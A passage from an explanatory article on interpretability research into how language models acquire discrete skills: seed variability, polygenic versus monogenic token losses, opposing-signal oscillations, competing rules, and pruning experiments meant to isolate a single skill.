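The models still formed two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with the largest token loss in each answer, so the split wasn't an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. One abrupt change did occur across sizes, when successful models first appeared at three layers or, in the tests of width, at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, although most models of that size still failed.

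To study larger models without training each from scratch, researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. Nearly all versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing or better. These versions shared most of their earlier training, so fully independent runs may vary more.

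### The order, the date or neither?

The broad order of acquisition repeats across models more reliably than the finer order. Michaelov and colleagues found the same sequence of behavioral phases across architectures, and Liu and colleagues' models generally learned to copy before they learned to translate. Changing how often tasks appear in the training data can reverse the finer order. Changing the random seed can also reverse it if the tasks are equally common and similarly difficult.

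The timing of acquisition is reproducible mainly for predictions that depend heavily on word frequency. Chang and colleagues found similar ages of acquisition across random seeds, and word frequency largely explained those ages. For abilities that depend on learning a particular attention pattern, the timing can differ widely between seeds and between model sizes, so the timing in one model is a poor guide to the timing in another.

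Sometimes neither the order nor the timing of acquisition can repeat, because models trained on the same kind of data learn different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Three-layer models typically scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

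## Which predictions do not fit a single unit?

Most tokens in real text don't fit the simplest version of the quantization model. In that version, each token in context depends on one quantum, and the loss on that token falls once, when the language model learns that quantum.

### Tokens that improve at several model sizes

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile for seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding and output tables. They inspected many individual tokens' curves of loss against model size. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. They call these tokens *monogenic*, because a single quantum could explain the drop. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are *polygenic*, meaning that several quanta affect their loss.

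Michaud and colleagues' main example of a sharp drop in loss comes from a news report on Indian politics, full of the names of politicians and parties. Their example of gradual improvement comes from a gardener's complaint that worms had spoiled the plums. The first prediction may depend on a single fact and the second on a mixture of grammar, topic and vocabulary. But the researchers classified the tokens by the shape of their loss curves and did not identify the quanta behind either prediction. They also describe these examples as extremes of a spectrum.

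The researchers had only one training run per model size, so they warn that a sharp drop in loss could be noise. They suggest training several seeds at each size and checking whether the mean loss falls smoothly. However, the mean could fall smoothly even if each model either has the quantum or lacks it, as with the average scores of Zhao and colleagues' addition models. Plotting the seeds separately would avoid this problem.

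The classification also assumes that larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones and add more. If a large model predicts a token in a completely different way from a small one, two improvements on that token do not necessarily mean that the prediction depends on two quanta.

### Four sharp drops that look like a straight line

Suppose a token depends on four units, each of which lowers its loss by 1 nat. The model learns them around steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and the middle 80% of each drop takes 2,200 steps. The table compares this token with one that depends on a single unit, which lowers the loss by 4 nats in the same number of steps as each of the smaller drops.

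| Step | Loss with one unit | Loss with four units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| 2,000 | 4.99 | 4.48 |
| 3,000 | 4.93 | 4.00 |
| 4,000 | 4.52 | 3.50 |
| 5,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 6,000 | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| 7,000 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| 8,000 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Between steps 2,000 and 8,000, the loss on the four-unit token falls by about 0.5 every 1,000 steps. The four drops make this decline only slightly uneven between the rows of the table, and ordinary noise would hide the unevenness.

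Gradual improvement is therefore compatible with discrete units, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a sharp curve means one unit and a smooth curve means several, no falling curve can be evidence against it. Six drops of the right heights can exactly reproduce any falling curve measured at seven model sizes, with one drop for each gap between sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain whole tasks in the same way. Performance should rise suddenly if a task's quanta are close together in the order of learning and gradually if they are far apart, so the explanation can fit either result after the fact.

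To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify the units independently. They could use tokens that depend on only one unit to estimate when the model learned each of the four, then predict the curve for the token that depends on all four before looking at it. The NAND experiment came close to this, because the height of the loss plateau could be calculated with arithmetic.

A single sharp drop in loss doesn't prove that a token depends on only one unit, either. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to compute the parity of four separate groups of four bits, as four simple tasks, and the parity of all 16 bits, as a composite task. A network that can compute only three of the four smaller parities does no better than chance on the composite task, because the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss on the composite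 task can't fall until the network can use all four, so it could drop just once even though the task depends on several units.

The composite was also very hard to learn alone. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite within 2 billion examples, compared with none of 40 when the data contained only the composite. The first layer may compute the four parities and the second combine them, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the simple tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which can't work this way.

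### Updates that help some examples and hurt others

The loss on a token can also rise during training. For example, when induction heads formed, the new tendency to copy made "Potter" less likely after "Mrs". In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) studied pairs of groups of training examples for which the same weight change has opposite effects on the loss. In a set of small photographs, a bright blue background usually means the picture shows a plane. Strengthening the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on pictures of planes against the sky but raises it on pictures of anything else against the sky.

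Their example from text is the colon, which is often followed by either "the" or a newline. Suppose the two are equally common and the model can't yet tell which will come next in a given context. If it gives the newline a probability of 80% and "the" 20%, its loss is 0.22 when the next token is a newline and 1.61 when it is "the". If an update reverses the probabilities, the losses swap. Each changes by 1.4 nats, but their average stays at 0.92.

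To find such groups, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained an 18-layer image classifier and, at a given step, picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. They sorted these images into groups by eye, without formally defining a group. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, and the swings grew until the overall loss spiked.

They also showed the network a plain sky-colored image at successive points in training. The probability it assigned to "plane" went up and down, and its internal response to the color grew rapidly, then slowly weakened as the network came to rely on other information. This doesn't fit the assumption that a model has either learned a quantum or not, because the link between sky and planes varied in strength.

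But the swings depend partly on the training method. When the researchers trained another image classifier with a very small learning rate, the response to such features kept growing without oscillating. In a small network, the Adam optimizer also followed a smoother path than ordinary gradient descent. Most of the experiments used image classifiers and calculated each update from the whole training set. The researchers found the same pattern in a text transformer, but it may be weaker in language models, which usually learn from small batches with optimizers like Adam.

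At every step, the loss rose on roughly half of the training images, close to the share of tokens POLCA discarded along each direction. Some of the discarded tokens may belong to opposing groups. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that oscillation reflects competition between skills needed for different examples, but POLCA's filters may remove some of the evidence for this.

Additional units could resolve many of these conflicts. Once a model can distinguish a colon that introduces a list from one in the middle of a sentence, it can improve on both groups at once.

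### Rules that compete to explain the same data

Whole rules can also compete, even when they give the same answer on every training example. Some of Wang and Murfet's transformers checked the nesting of parentheses, while others counted them. Some of Zhao and colleagues' models formed questions by grammar, and others by word order. In both experiments, the same training example can depend on different units in different models. Researchers therefore can't assign a token to a unit from the text alone, and clusters from one model may not describe how another makes the same predictions.

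Some models, including many of Zhao and colleagues' three-layer ones, do not settle on either rule. Relatedly, Kangaslahti and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qin and colleagues as evidence that performance on edge cases can oscillate until the model develops the relevant abilities, even while the loss looks stable.

One mechanism could produce both stable and unstable runs. Suppose each rule adds to the score of the answer it favors, and the softmax function turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the correct answer's score is 5 higher, the model gives that answer a probability of 99%, and small changes to the weights barely affect it. If the difference moves between −1 and 1, the probability moves between 27% and 73%, so the preferred answer keeps changing.

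The switch from one rule to the other can also look more abrupt than the learning behind it. If the correct rule's lead grows steadily from −5 to 5, accuracy on examples where the rules disagree jumps from 0 to 100% when the lead passes zero, without either rule having to appear or disappear. To describe such a model, researchers would need to know which units it has learned and how strong each one is.

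### Can pruning separate one skill from another?

If every unit had its own neurons, researchers could remove one skill and leave the rest intact. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues tried to do this to make specialized models, which might be cheaper to run and have fewer dangerous abilities. They used *pruning*, permanently removing parts of a network.

Their test networks had two hidden layers and learned two separate families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple tasks and one composite task. The researchers tried to keep the first family's composite and remove the second's:

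1. Remove each neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on the first composite changes.
2. Prune the neurons with the smallest effects.
3. Train the remaining network on the first composite for another 1,000 steps.

Accuracy on the first composite usually fell quickly during pruning, but the extra training could restore it even after the researchers removed many neurons. Because 1,000 steps are too few to learn the composite from scratch, part of the original mechanism must have survived. But in many networks, part of the mechanism for the second composite survived too, since the researchers could often recover some performance on it even after pruning as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first skill.

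The amount of overlap between the skills depended strongly on the random seed. In some networks, pruning for one composite did remove the other, so the overlap is not inherent to the tasks. Ordinary training does not favor putting each skill in its own neurons, so whether a network does so may be partly a matter of chance.

The researchers could also separate the skills by changing the network before pruning it. They trained it on the first composite for 10,000 steps with a penalty called *group lasso*:

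R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron),

where the sum runs over all the neurons. The penalty shrinks each neuron's weight vector at the same rate, whatever its length, so neurons that contribute little to the chosen skill end up near zero. In the network they illustrate, the researchers could then prune more neurons without losing the first composite, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. This shows that a network can hold one skill without the other. It doesn't show that the skills were separate beforehand, because the extra training changed the network and might have erased the second skill even without the penalty.

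Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, to specialize it in predicting Python code. They estimated each neuron's importance from the loss gradient, since removing neurons one at a time would have taken too much computation. Pruning the neurons that seemed least important quickly raised the loss, but a little more training on Python brought it back down. After a moderate amount of this training, pruning neurons at random worked as well as pruning by estimated importance.

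The result suggests that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none detectable with these estimates. It is weaker evidence about single units, because predicting Python involves many skills, such as closing brackets, reusing variable names and writing comments in English, some of which other kinds of text also require. The estimates also correlated only moderately with the true effect of removing a neuron. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show which other skills survived.

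Pruning neurons cannot always isolate one skill from another, even when the two are completely separate. Suppose two neurons have activities x and y, and one skill uses x + y while another uses x − y. These combinations are at right angles, so a researcher could remove either without affecting the other, but deleting either neuron damages both skills. This is why Marks and colleagues built their circuits from sparse features, and why POLCA uses directions that can involve every weight.

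### Which exceptions count against units?

More units, or links between them, could explain many of the exceptions. Predicting a polygenic token may require several units, and predicting a token the model never learns may require one it hasn't acquired. When a model learns a composite skill before its parts, it may have learned a separate way to do the composite. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of quanta might make more sense than independent quanta. But each of these explanations assumes something that researchers have yet to identify, so it can reconcile the exceptions with the theory but isn't evidence for it.

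Rules that compete and features that strengthen and weaken are a greater problem for quanta, because a quantum is either learned or not. Both are compatible with a looser definition of a unit that allows its strength to change. Skills that share neurons are evidence only against the idea that each unit has its own parts of the network.

Stronger evidence against abrupt acquisition would be a token whose prediction depends on one unit but improves gradually in every run. Researchers would first have to confirm the dependence by disabling the unit. Evidence against units of any kind would be harder to obtain. Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's general ability comes from a single unified algorithm instead of many specialized circuits. If so, fully removing one skill should damage many unrelated ones, even when researchers can target any direction in the network, not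 just individual neurons.
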